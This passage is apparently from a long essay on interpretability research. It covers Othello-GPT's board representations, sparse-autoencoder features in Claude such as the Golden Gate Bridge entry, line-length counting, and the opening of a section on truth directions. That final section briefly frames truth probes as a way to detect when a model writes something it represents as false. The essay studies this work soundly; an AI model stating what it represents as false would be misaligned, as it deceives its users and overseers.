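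If six moves were legal on the altered board, the researchers took the network's top six predictions and counted every illegal move among them and every legal move missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors per edit, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the edit. Since the two lists are equally long, each illegal move displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs and at least 94% of the edits must have produced exactly the right list. The average was even lower, 0.06 compared with 2.59, on boards that no legal game can reach. The network can't have learned responses to those whole boards, so each square's state seems to have its usual effect on the predictions even when the board is unfamiliar.

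Editing a single layer was less effective. In one example, the researchers changed the colour of C4, but the probe decoded the original colour again from the next layer. The change lasted only when they repeated it in later layers. The network apparently computes the board state more than once, so a test that removes the board state from only one layer could easily miss its effect.

### "Mine" and "yours"

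Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, did badly at first. About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that classified every empty square correctly and assigned colours to the rest at random would be right about 76% of the time. The linear probes were right 77% to 80% of the time, which suggests they detected hardly any information about colour. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

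In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99% of the time from the fourth layer onwards.

A calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 for a disc labelled "mine" and −1 for one labelled "yours", and let b be 1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does.

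| m | b | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | black |
| −1 | −1 | black |
| 1 | −1 | white |
| −1 | 1 | white |

If a layer has one direction for m and another for b, a linear probe can read m directly but can't read the disc's colour. Any weighted sum of m and b either has opposite signs in the two black cases or is zero in both, and the same is true of the two white cases, so no cut-off separates black from white. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by b, which gives 1 for black and −1 for white.

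Whether the network has a simple direction for a feature depends on which feature the researcher has in mind. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network, and add that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder". They imagine finding a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two bodies. This unit represents distance nonlinearly, but Newton's law of gravity uses the squared distance, so that may be the more natural feature.

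The rules of Othello, however, give a reason to prefer "mine" that doesn't depend on taste. If every disc on the board changed colour and the other player were about to move, the legal moves would be the same. Changing a disc from "mine" to "yours" can make a move illegal whichever colour is about to move. "Mine" is therefore the proportional cause, like "red" in the pigeon example, and "black with Black to move" is too specific, like "scarlet". The two groups' edits also changed the same property, because Li and colleagues did not change whose turn it was. When they made a white disc black with Black to move, they also changed it from "yours" to "mine".

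With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could make edits simply by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activity in each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way produced 0.10 errors on average, slightly fewer than the earlier method. Erasing a disc produced 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without an edit.

### Many rules for one board

A person would work out the board by replaying the game one move at a time, which can take 60 steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers in which to compute it. It also can't build on the boards it computed for earlier moves, because those boards are finished in layers too late to help compute the current one, as a reader points out in a comment on Lin and colleagues' *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024).

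Lin and colleagues found evidence that the network instead combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board. According to one rule, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be "theirs" (the post's word for "yours"). The rule also applies when B4 or C4 is really "mine", and the network then gets these squares right only in later layers.

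*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes a more regular family of rules. Each rule specifies a direction and the number of discs to flip before the line reaches a disc belonging to the other player. Lin and colleagues couldn't exclude a single compact algorithm operating alongside the local rules, though they thought it unlikely.

The network also needs rules to get from the board to the legal moves. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal. H3, for example, has sixteen, with six along its row, five along its column and five along its diagonals. One diagonal pattern has "yours" on G4 and "mine" on F5, and one row pattern has "yours" on G3 and "mine" on F3. For 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns, they found a unit in the fourth, fifth or sixth layer that detects the pattern almost perfectly, though the same unit often detects other patterns for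 the same move.

A rule that works out who owns G4 is an earlier cause of the network's representation of the board state, as a recent move is, rather than a realiser of it. The realiser is the resulting activation pattern, with whatever measurement it has along the direction for G4. Different rules can produce different patterns with the same measurement. The units that detect diagonals and rows come later and help produce the prediction.

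### One prediction, two standards

Suppose the network gives H3 a high probability in a position where G4 is "yours", F5 is "mine", and no other line makes H3 legal. The way the network represented G4 and F5 can explain why it treated H3 as legal rather than illegal, but not why H3 came slightly ahead of another legal move, because the network learned to give all legal moves roughly equal probabilities.

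This claim largely meets the conditions for a program explanation. The probes were trained on real boards, not on the network's predictions, so they identify the representation independently of those predictions. A high value along the direction for "G4 is yours" ensures that the units are in one of the many states that give that value. The edits suggest that most of these states would have the same effect, and that changing G4 to "mine" would remove H3 from the list.

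This explanation holds whichever rule the network used to determine the state of G4. Many different games can leave the same disc on G4, just as many arrangements of molecules can have the same temperature. Having several rules would be a problem for the explanation only if some of them affected the prediction without going through the board representation.

A broader explanation, that the network represented a board on which H3 was legal, also qualifies as a causal explanation. If H3 is legal, at least one of the sixteen patterns is present, and each pattern tends to activate some units that promote H3. The explanation doesn't specify which units, just as "some atoms were decaying" doesn't specify which atoms.

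The philosopher Martin Davies set a stricter standard in 1990, when he asked what it takes for a network to know a rule tacitly. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains that tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge, where a system stores the rule and looks it up, and mere conformity, where it gives the right answers by any means. For tacit knowledge, Davies required that the inputs and outputs have meanings and that the processing be causally systematic, meaning that when several transitions from input to output follow a common pattern, a single component mediates them all. He called this component a causal common factor, and he also required the inputs that fall under the rule to share some property that engages it.

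Two networks might both answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, however someone words the question. If one network has a common factor for the fact, changing that factor will change its answer to every wording, but if the other has memorised each wording separately, changing one stored answer will leave the rest unchanged. Interventions can therefore distinguish the two networks even if they otherwise behave identically.

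Davies thought that distributed networks would fail, because their patterns for the same thing vary with context, as Smolensky's coffee patterns do. Budding replies that his requirement was too strict. In language models, inputs with similar meanings produce similar patterns, and she thinks this similarity is enough for one component to process them all. As evidence, she cites Meng and colleagues' edits of single facts, which usually carried over to reworded prompts.

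Budding calls this evidence preliminary because the edits are imperfect and a common factor might extend over several layers. Another problem is that an edit that writes a new fact into the weights may create a common factor instead of finding one. If a model originally used a different route for each wording, a strong enough edit could override them all, and the new answer would generalise to every wording. Removing a component is a better test, because if the component is the common factor, every transition that depends on it should fail.

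Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, carried out a test of this kind on legal moves. They fitted each unit with a decision tree, which predicts the unit's activity from a few yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees did well for 913 of the 2,048 units in the fifth layer that they examined. For each playable square, the researchers then chose two patterns that would make a move there legal, and set the units for one of them to zero. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the central sixteen:

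| Effect on the move | Positions with the pattern whose units they removed | Positions with the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Share of cases falling below 10% of the original probability | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Share of cases falling below 1% of the original probability | 7.7% | 0.76% |

If one component computed whether H3 was legal in every position, removing it should have done similar damage in both columns. The difference suggests that the network largely handles the diagonal and the row separately. So it doesn't seem to have tacit knowledge of the general rule for legal moves, even though it conforms to the rule almost perfectly. The separation isn't complete, because the removal also did some damage in positions with the other pattern. Singh and colleagues also hadn't found everything that promotes these moves, since the probability stayed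 above 10% of its original value in most positions with the targeted pattern.

The result is different for a smaller set of inferences, those that involve the state of a single square. The state of G4 affects several moves besides H3, and Nanda and colleagues' edits correctly changed the whole list of predictions, as expected if those predictions share a common factor. The same direction seems to mediate between whichever rules led to "G4 is yours" and whichever moves depend on it. On this evidence, the representation of a square meets both standards, while the rule for legal moves supports a program explanation but does not meet Davies's standard.

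These observations would separate the two standards for H3:

| Observation | The board explains the prediction | One component applies the rule for legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Changing G4 removes H3 whenever H3's legality depends on G4 | supports it | neutral |
| Removing some units disables the diagonal patterns and spares the rows | compatible | counts against it |
| Removing some units disables all sixteen patterns equally | compatible | supports it |
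| H3 stays on the list after G4 changes in every layer | counts against it | neutral |

One could object that sixteen separate checks may still amount to one algorithm. In another comment on Lin and colleagues' post, a reader points out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also becomes a long series of local checks when a computer runs it. If those checks ran at the same time, they might look unrelated. The reader suggests asking whether a short description would generate all of them. A short description does generate the 1,036 patterns, by taking each square and direction and allowing every possible number of opposing discs.

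This shows that the collection is orderly, but the short description needn't correspond to anything in the network. Davies would still ask for a component. *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* allows that implicit rules might be psychologically real without being causally efficacious, and that would fit the general rule here. The rule can summarise what the detectors do and explain why they resemble one another without being an extra cause of the prediction for H3.

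### Moves that come before the board

The board state is a less secure explanation of the network's predictions late in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where probes first decoded the whole board correctly with the layer where the network's top predictions first matched the legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, the correct predictions often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. This still happened when the researchers checked the probes only on the squares that made each move legal.

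By that stage most empty squares are becoming legal moves, so the network could do well with a simpler rule, such as one based on the discs around each empty square. If it used such a rule, its representation of the board wouldn't have produced the prediction, and the explanation would fail in that case, even if a probe could accurately read the board a layer later.

Editing the network's representation of the board still worked in these positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. This shows that the representation can control the predictions late in the game, but not that it normally produces them. The network may have two ways of computing the same list of moves, and the edit may override the simpler one. An experimenter could test this by making the board unreadable in every layer while leaving the early predictions alone. If the list stayed the same, the network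 would not have needed its board representation in that position.

### Does it amount to a model of the board?

Some recent philosophical work accepts that Othello-GPT has an internal model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the probe results to hearing someone call out moves, finding two kinds of seed laid out in a grid that matches your game, and concluding that the caller must be using the grid. Li and colleagues' edits are like moving a seed and hearing the calls change. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits the network with a model of the rules as well as the board. The evidence for a model of the rules is weaker if the network checks diagonals and rows with largely different units.

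Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the search in seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They reported accuracies of up to 99% when matching the models' activity to the board without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar board features. So the result extends beyond one small transformer. Only interventions could show whether each model uses these features.

It also matters whether the network has one model of the board or 64 models of separate squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, a structure that a collection of separate probes ignores. The alternative is Smolensky's scheme, in which squares are roles and the states "mine", "yours" and "empty" are fillers. If "mine" has one vector that combines with the vector for each square,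 the directions for different squares will be systematically related, and the paper's title reports shared structure of this kind. A shared vector would be a candidate for a common factor across squares if later layers also process "mine" in the same way for every square.

*MetaOthello* (2026) varies the game instead. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, and in another it deletes the trapped discs. A third keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the names of the squares, so the same game becomes a different list of tokens. If a network trained on both vocabularies represented the board with the same directions in each, that representation could not depend on the particular tokens. Under Davies's standard, moving a direction's value from a game in one vocabulary to a game in the other would be an especially good test.

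Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report the most sceptical results in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained networks further on small invented tasks where the right answer depended only on the board, such as predicting a 0 or 1 assigned to each board at random. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that end in the same position, and often different answers for games that end in different ones. They measured both tendencies over many such tasks and found that the networks grouped games by their legal next moves more than by their boards.

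This doesn't contradict the editing experiments. A network can use the board in its middle layers to find the legal moves and then carry mainly the moves forward. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes are consistent with this, since their error rose from 1.7% after the seventh layer to 4.6% after the eighth. If further training relies mostly on the last layers, the legal moves will be easiest for it to use. The board could then explain why the network predicted H3 and still be a poor guide to what the network will do when trained on a new Othello task.

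## Dictionary features in Claude: the Golden Gate Bridge and the length of a line

Researchers knew from the rules of Othello which variables to look for inside the network. No such list exists for a language model that can write about almost anything, and researchers who test only the concepts they think of may miss the ones the model uses. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that produces a list automatically. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each of the model's activation patterns as a sum of a few entries. Ramsey and colleagues conceded in 1990 that a hidden discrete encoding would seriously undermine their argument, and a dictionary whose entries switch on and off separately looks like a candidate for such an encoding.

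Researchers usually call the dictionary entries "features", but whether an entry represents a feature, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge, is a separate question.

### How a dictionary gets its entries

Each entry has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder calculates the entry's activity from the activation pattern in the same way as an ordinary unit, with a weighted sum, a bias and ReLU. The decoder is a direction, which the entry adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activity. If x is the original pattern, f₁ is the activity of the first entry and d₁ is its direction, the reconstruction is

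x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their autoencoders to make this loss as small as possible on average:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the entries, and λ sets its weight. Multiplying each activity by the length of its direction prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions to compensate.

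Suppose a layer has two units. The first measures how strongly a text concerns San Francisco, and the second how strongly it concerns bridges. A text about the Golden Gate Bridge produces the pattern (3, 4). The dictionary has an entry for San Francisco with direction (1, 0), one for bridges with direction (0, 1), and a combined entry with direction (0.6, 0.8). Let b be zero and λ be 0.1.

| Entries used | Activity | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
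|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge only | 4 | (0, 4) | 9 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| San Francisco and bridge | 3 and 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Combined | 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Combined, slightly weaker | 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The middle two rows both reconstruct the pattern perfectly, but the row with the combined entry has a smaller penalty. Training therefore tends to give a common combination its own entry if the dictionary has room, even when the model contains only the two simpler measurements. The last row has the lowest loss although its reconstruction is slightly wrong. Templeton and colleagues list this effect, called shrinkage, among the method's known faults.

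### The Golden Gate Bridge entry

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries, on activity from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token (a word or piece of a word).

They searched for interesting entries mainly by giving the model a short text and checking which entries were most active. At the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active entry in the largest dictionary was one that responded to that particular bridge. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to the names of specific bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

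The bridge entry's strongest activity came almost entirely from references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. It had the highest average activity of any entry on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek.

The entry was less specific when weakly active, responding to things such as other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the entry is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues reply in effect that strong activity has the most influence on the model. That is reasonable, but it means that the entry's activity is poor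 evidence that Claude was representing the bridge unless the activity was high. Templeton and colleagues also found it harder to measure how often the entry misses texts that do concern the bridge.

The researchers then held the entry at ten times its highest observed activity, and the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic also increased the entry's activity in a version of the model called Golden Gate Claude, whose answers focused on the bridge whatever the user asked.

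### Detecting, steering and explaining

One could conclude from these results that the entry detects the bridge, that raising it makes the model talk about the bridge, or that it explains why the model mentioned the bridge in an ordinary answer. The texts and pictures support the first claim, and the steering experiment supports the second.

Steering provides some evidence about how later layers use the direction. The researchers had interpreted the entry only from texts that activated it. They then raised its activation on texts where it was inactive, and the model's behaviour matched their interpretation. A direction unrelated to the bridge would be unlikely to produce this match.

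But no ordinary text makes the entry ten times as active as its observed maximum, so the experiment resembles cracking the glass container with a hammer. Suppose a user asks which bridge connects San Francisco with Marin County, and the model answers correctly. The bridge entry might become active only after the model has written the name. In that case, the entry would detect the bridge and could make the model talk about it, but it would have played no part in choosing the answer.

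To explain an ordinary answer, researchers need to lower an entry's activation on the prompt that produced the answer. Templeton and colleagues did this with other entries on the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They set each active entry to zero, one at a time, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany", its most likely wrong answer. The five entries with the largest effects responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

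They then asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the answer begins with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers entries again had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles entries did not. This is good evidence that the California entry contributed to "Sacramento" by representing the state, and not just because it helps with questions about Bryant in general. They could not have learned this from its activity alone, since it was only the 97th most active entry across the prompt. Only three of the ten most active entries were among the ten with the largest effects.

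Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a favourable example. With alternatives other than "Albany", the most important entries could concern trivia questions or places in general. Those entries may help explain why the model named a city, but not why that city was Sacramento.

The evidence is more varied for an entry that responds to addition in computer code. It became active on a function called "bar" when the code defined "bar" as adding two numbers, but not as multiplying them. It ranked among the ten most influential entries when the model had to work out the result of a function that adds. When the researchers raised it to five times its maximum on code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model gave the result as 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. The evidence for detection, for steering and for a role in ordinary answers all points to addition.

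### Splitting and absorption

Even if an entry helps to explain an answer, it may not be a unit of the model. Templeton and colleagues compared a sample of entries with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the entries, the most similar neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the entry. So most entries don't correspond to a separate part of Claude, although each is a separate part of the autoencoder.

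The dictionary entries might still correspond to a fixed set of directions that Claude uses. If so, larger dictionaries should find more of these directions and keep the old ones. Some entries fit this pattern. The two larger dictionaries contained a group of earthquake entries with no nearby counterpart in the smallest one. But other entries divide into several, a process called splitting. One San Francisco entry in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

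Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested more systematically whether dictionaries find a fixed set of units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. They trained eight dictionaries on the language model GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some entries improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made it worse because the smaller dictionary already contained that information, which was then counted twice.

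By their measure, 657 of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary had no close match in the smallest. One of these entries responded to "make sure". The smallest dictionary was therefore incomplete, but many entries in the larger ones were not basic.

To show this, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four others. The entry for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into entries for science, famous people, space, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. When another language model was given only descriptions of the parts, it picked the original entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the decomposition is itself approximate.

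This happens because the penalty favours one combined entry over several simpler ones. Enlarging a dictionary therefore doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the model's own parts, even if the model has some.

The same penalty can make a general entry stay at zero on an obvious instance. In the earlier example, the reconstruction of (3, 4) with the smallest penalty uses the combined entry alone and leaves the San Francisco entry at zero, although the pattern measures 3 along the San Francisco direction. An encoder can easily do this by subtracting three-quarters of the second unit's value from the first to compute the San Francisco entry's activity. That activity is then 3 on the pattern (3, 0) and 0 on (3, 4). Researchers call this absorption, because the specific entry has taken over part of what the general one represented.

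Absorption can make a causal test misleading. Suppose an experimenter sets the San Francisco entry to zero on a text about the Golden Gate Bridge. The entry was already at zero, so nothing changes, and the experimenter may conclude that San Francisco made no difference to the answer. But subtracting the San Francisco direction, (3, 0), from the pattern might change the answer completely. A null result from setting an entry to zero is therefore weak evidence that the concept made no difference, unless the experimenter also tests the direction.

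Dictionaries can also differ when their size and data are the same, because training starts from random values determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose reported this in their 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. If an entry appears with one seed and not another, its presence in the dictionary isn't by itself evidence that the model has a corresponding unit.

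### What the dictionary leaves over

The reconstructions are also incomplete. Templeton and colleagues report that their dictionaries left up to 35% of the variation in Claude's activity unexplained. They found entries for only about 60% of the London boroughs in the largest dictionary, although Claude could list every borough when asked. A missing entry doesn't mean the model lacks the information, because it can identify New York City by combining "large city that is not a capital" with "in New York state".

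When Leask and colleagues increased the number of dictionary entries for GPT-2 128-fold, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. Reconstructions from the largest dictionary preserved 98% of the predictive performance that the model would lose if the layer's activity were set to zero. That is a good result on average, but the part of the pattern that the dictionary leaves out could still decide a particular answer. Someone who attributes an answer to an entry should check that the effect doesn't come from that part.

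It is also uncertain how much a dictionary adds to simpler methods. In a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues made directions by subtracting the model's activity on some examples from its activity on others. Most of these directions failed to steer the model as expected, even where dictionary entries succeeded. But the researchers used only a handful of examples for each direction and don't claim that dictionaries are better in general. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a more basic comparison between sparse autoencoders and random baselines, which serve the same purpose as the untrained networks in the equality experiment.

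### Several dictionaries for one model

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. This can sound like giving up on causal explanation, since it seems odd for the causes of an answer to depend on which dictionary a researcher chooses.

Proportionality can favour different dictionaries for different answers. A geographer can divide the same country into postcodes, counties or river basins. None of these is the single correct division, but river basins explain floods much better than the other two. Similarly, if a model correctly names Einstein's profession, the "scientist" component may be the better explanation, because the answer would have been similar for Marie Curie. If the model correctly names Ulm as his birthplace, the whole Einstein entry explains more, because "German" and "scientist" together fit many people born elsewhere.

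With one dictionary, setting the San Francisco entry to zero may leave an answer unchanged, while with another, subtracting the San Francisco direction changes it. Both results can be true of the same model because the interventions are different. They seem to give conflicting evidence about whether San Francisco contributed to the answer only because both interventions are called "removing San Francisco".

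So a feature claim requires dictionary entries that support correct predictions about interventions, but it doesn't require a canonical dictionary, and neither does Jackson and Pettit's account. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy, meaning that one entry can carry several contents and several entries can carry the same content. If entries are redundant, an experimenter who removes only one may see no effect, just as Alice would still have gone to her office to send e-mail.

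### Tracing a route through the entries

Removing entries one at a time shows which ones matter but not how they are connected. An attribution graph diagrams these connections for a single prompt. Its points are active entries, and its links show how strongly each entry excites or inhibits later entries and the possible outputs. Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found a path from Dallas to Austin that passed through entries for Texas.

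Attributions usually only estimate the effect of removing an entry. Templeton and colleagues calculated how fast the output would change if the activity moved slightly along an entry's direction, then multiplied this by the entry's actual activity. The estimate is exact when later layers only add and multiply by fixed weights, but ReLU can make it wrong. Suppose two entries each contribute 2 to a later unit that subtracts 3 and applies ReLU, giving an output of 1. A small reduction in either contribution lowers the output by the same amount, so each entry gets an attribution of 2. But setting either entry to zero lowers the output by only 1, from 1 to 0. In the case studies on Claude 3 Sonnet, attributions had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects of removing entries, which is high enough to shortlist entries for removal tests but not to replace those tests.

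A graph also splits, absorbs or omits whatever features its dictionary does. A link can show that one entry influenced another without showing the operation between them. This limitation mattered in a study of how Claude decides where to end a line.

### Counting characters

Many texts have lines of limited width, such as old e-mails and court rulings. To continue one of these texts, a language model has to predict when the next word won't fit. But it receives the text as tokens, with no information about how many characters each contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this prediction.

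In the main example, the lines hold 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which takes up ten characters including its space and full stop. Claude should therefore start a new line, and it gave this a probability of 0.79.

An attribution graph suggested the following steps. Some entries responded to the number of characters in the current line, and others to the width of the previous line. Together they activated entries for the distance to the limit. These entries and one for the word "aluminum" then activated an entry that predicts a new line when the next word is too long to fit.

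The researchers found ten entries for the character count in a dictionary of ten million. Each was active over a range of counts, such as about 35 to 55 characters for one and about 45 to 65 for another. Because the ranges overlapped, two or three entries were usually active together, and their relative strengths indicated the count.

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the model's activation patterns for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and 95% of their variation lay in six dimensions. Nearby counts had nearby positions on the curve. The ten entries approximated the curve well, with slight kinks, much as short straight segments approximate a circle.

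The model stores the count along a curve, but a linear probe could still account for 98.5% of the count's variation. Someone who relied on the probe might have wrongly concluded that the model stores the count as a distance along a single direction. The probe showed one way to read the count from the curve, but it didn't show how the model uses the curve.

### Changing the count

Removing the curve's six dimensions from an early layer seriously harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a new line. As a baseline, the researchers also removed six random dimensions. The test could have been misleading if the curve's dimensions also carried other features, but the researchers argue that such superposition is less likely there because the model is nearly always keeping a count.

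To change the count itself, they subtracted the average pattern for the actual count and added the average for another:

new pattern = original pattern − average for 42 + average for the chosen count

They made this change in three early layers and at the last two tokens, keeping the two character counts six apart, as in the original text. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether Claude started a new line. A similar change to the representation of the number of characters remaining, which lies mostly in two dimensions, also affected whether it did.

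These interventions are much closer to the model's normal activity than holding an entry at ten times its maximum. The inserted values are averages from real texts, and each count corresponds to a state Claude reaches constantly. The interventions also change the count while leaving most of the pattern unchanged, which makes it more likely that the count caused the new prediction.

Another experiment changed the text rather than the activity. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some of them normally carry it from one line break to the next. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that in records of changes to computer code, these heads carry information from the symbols "@@" instead. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium text, the heads responded to it and the prediction of a new line became much weaker.

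Any insertion might confuse a model, so the researchers tested 180 pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, and the new line remained the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols used in code, and the disruption tended to be greater when the heads responded more strongly to the insertion. This supports a claim about ordinary predictions, because the model's own processing produced the mistaken count.

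*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that, in a small model that learned to predict line breaks, removing the dimensions for the count had no effect early in training. As the curve formed, the same removal did increasing damage and made the model less likely to predict a new line. The curve therefore became important at about the time the model learned the task.

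### The curve or the pieces

Gurnee and colleagues regard the entries and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. Both can be accurate, so the question is which explains more. For the aluminium sentence, one could cite any of these as the reason that Claude started a new line:

| Proposed cause | How it compares |
|---|---|
| The entry for 35 to 55 characters was active | Too broad: it would also be active at 36, when the word would fit |
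| The count was 42 | Too narrow: any count from 41 to 50 would have the same result |
| The next word was longer than the space left | Matches the condition for a new line |

The relation between the space left and the length of the next word explains this prediction best, better than an entry for the count or a point on the curve. Late in the model, these two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular sets of directions, and a weighted sum can roughly separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary distinguished line breaks fairly well but imperfectly, partly because Claude doesn't always predict the right word.

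The curve is more useful for explaining how Claude finds the space left in a line. Suppose, in a simplified version, that each character counts for 2 degrees around a circle. A count of 42 lies at 84 degrees and a line width of 50 lies at 100 degrees. An attention head can turn the count forward by 16 degrees and then take the dot product, which is 1 because the two now point the same way. For a count of 49 in a line of 100 characters, the same turn puts the count at 114 degrees while the width lies at 200, so the dot product is only 0.07. The head therefore responds when about eight characters remain, whatever the width of the line.

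If both quantities were distances along a single direction, a dot product could only multiply them. It would give 2,100 for 42 and 50, but 4,900 for 49 and 100, even though the second line has far more room. The shape of the representation therefore affects what the model can compute. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that perform this kind of turn by different amounts. No single head carried the distance to the end of the line. One gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the sum of the heads' outputs distinguished the two.

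One could also describe this operation by listing how strongly each entry for the count interacts with each entry for the width. The list might be correct, but it wouldn't show why the interactions follow a regular pattern or why one head works for many widths. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra complication a "complexity tax". Their geometric account avoids some of it by treating all the interactions as the result of one rotation.

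### Whether continuity matters

A curve creates problems for the assumption that every feature is a direction that can be turned up and down. In the circular version, a count of 20 is at 40 degrees and a count of 40 is at 80 degrees. The sum of their patterns points to 60 degrees, which is the position for a count of 30, not for their total of 60. Raising the entry for 35 to 55 characters to ten times its maximum would push the activity far from the pattern for any real count, rather than represent 350 characters or more.

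The count can still be a cause even though it is represented on a continuous curve. An experimenter can treat position on the curve as a variable and move the activity to another position, as Gurnee and colleagues did. Continuity mainly affects which intervention to use. If a feature lies on a curve, the right intervention moves the activity along the curve, because adding a fixed direction may produce a state that represents nothing.

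The curve's division into entries is also less arbitrary than one might expect. Dictionaries of different sizes divided it into similar ranges, which Gurnee and colleagues consider canonical in some sense. They suggest that the start of the line acts as a fixed point from which the ranges develop. Some splitting still occurred, with several entries covering about 20 to 45 characters but responding differently to the width of the line. Leask and colleagues' result therefore doesn't mean that dictionaries are equally arbitrary everywhere, and the stability of entries should be tested for each feature.

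### Current practice

The study of line length combined several methods, and it shows why researchers still use dictionaries despite their faults. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and interventions alone and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. The dictionary entries led them to the count and the width. They couldn't tell from examples of text what many of these entries represented, and understood them only after testing them on text with lines of known length. They then had to examine the attention heads to discover the rotation.

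Anthropic's July 2026 paper on verbalizable representations starts from average effects on the output, so it doesn't choose directions just because they reconstruct activity efficiently. Its approach still has the problem with averages that arose for the Dallas sentence.

Dictionaries are therefore most useful for suggesting what to test. For the line break, researchers could calculate the correct character count for any text and check whether the model's activity followed it. This kind of check is much harder for a feature such as truth, where a direction that works on one set of sentences may not work on another.

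## Truth directions that change with context

A direction that marked statements as true or false could reveal when a model writes something it represents as false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reported such a direction in the LLaMA-2 language models. It used short, unambiguous statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and measured the model's activity at the full stop.

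They chose this position after a swapping experiment. They gave a model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then copied activity into this run from one in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", one token and one layer at a time, and measured how much each copy shifted the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Copying the activity at the city's name shifted the output, as one would expect, but so did copying the activity at the end of the statement. The model has processed the whole statement by that point, so the activity there could represent whether the statement is true.

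The simplest way to find a truth direction is to average the patterns for true statements and subtract the average for false ones. A probe then measures where new statements fall along this direction. In an intervention, researchers move the pattern for a false statement along the direction and check whether the model now calls the statement true. Marks and Tegmark's interventions made models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false.

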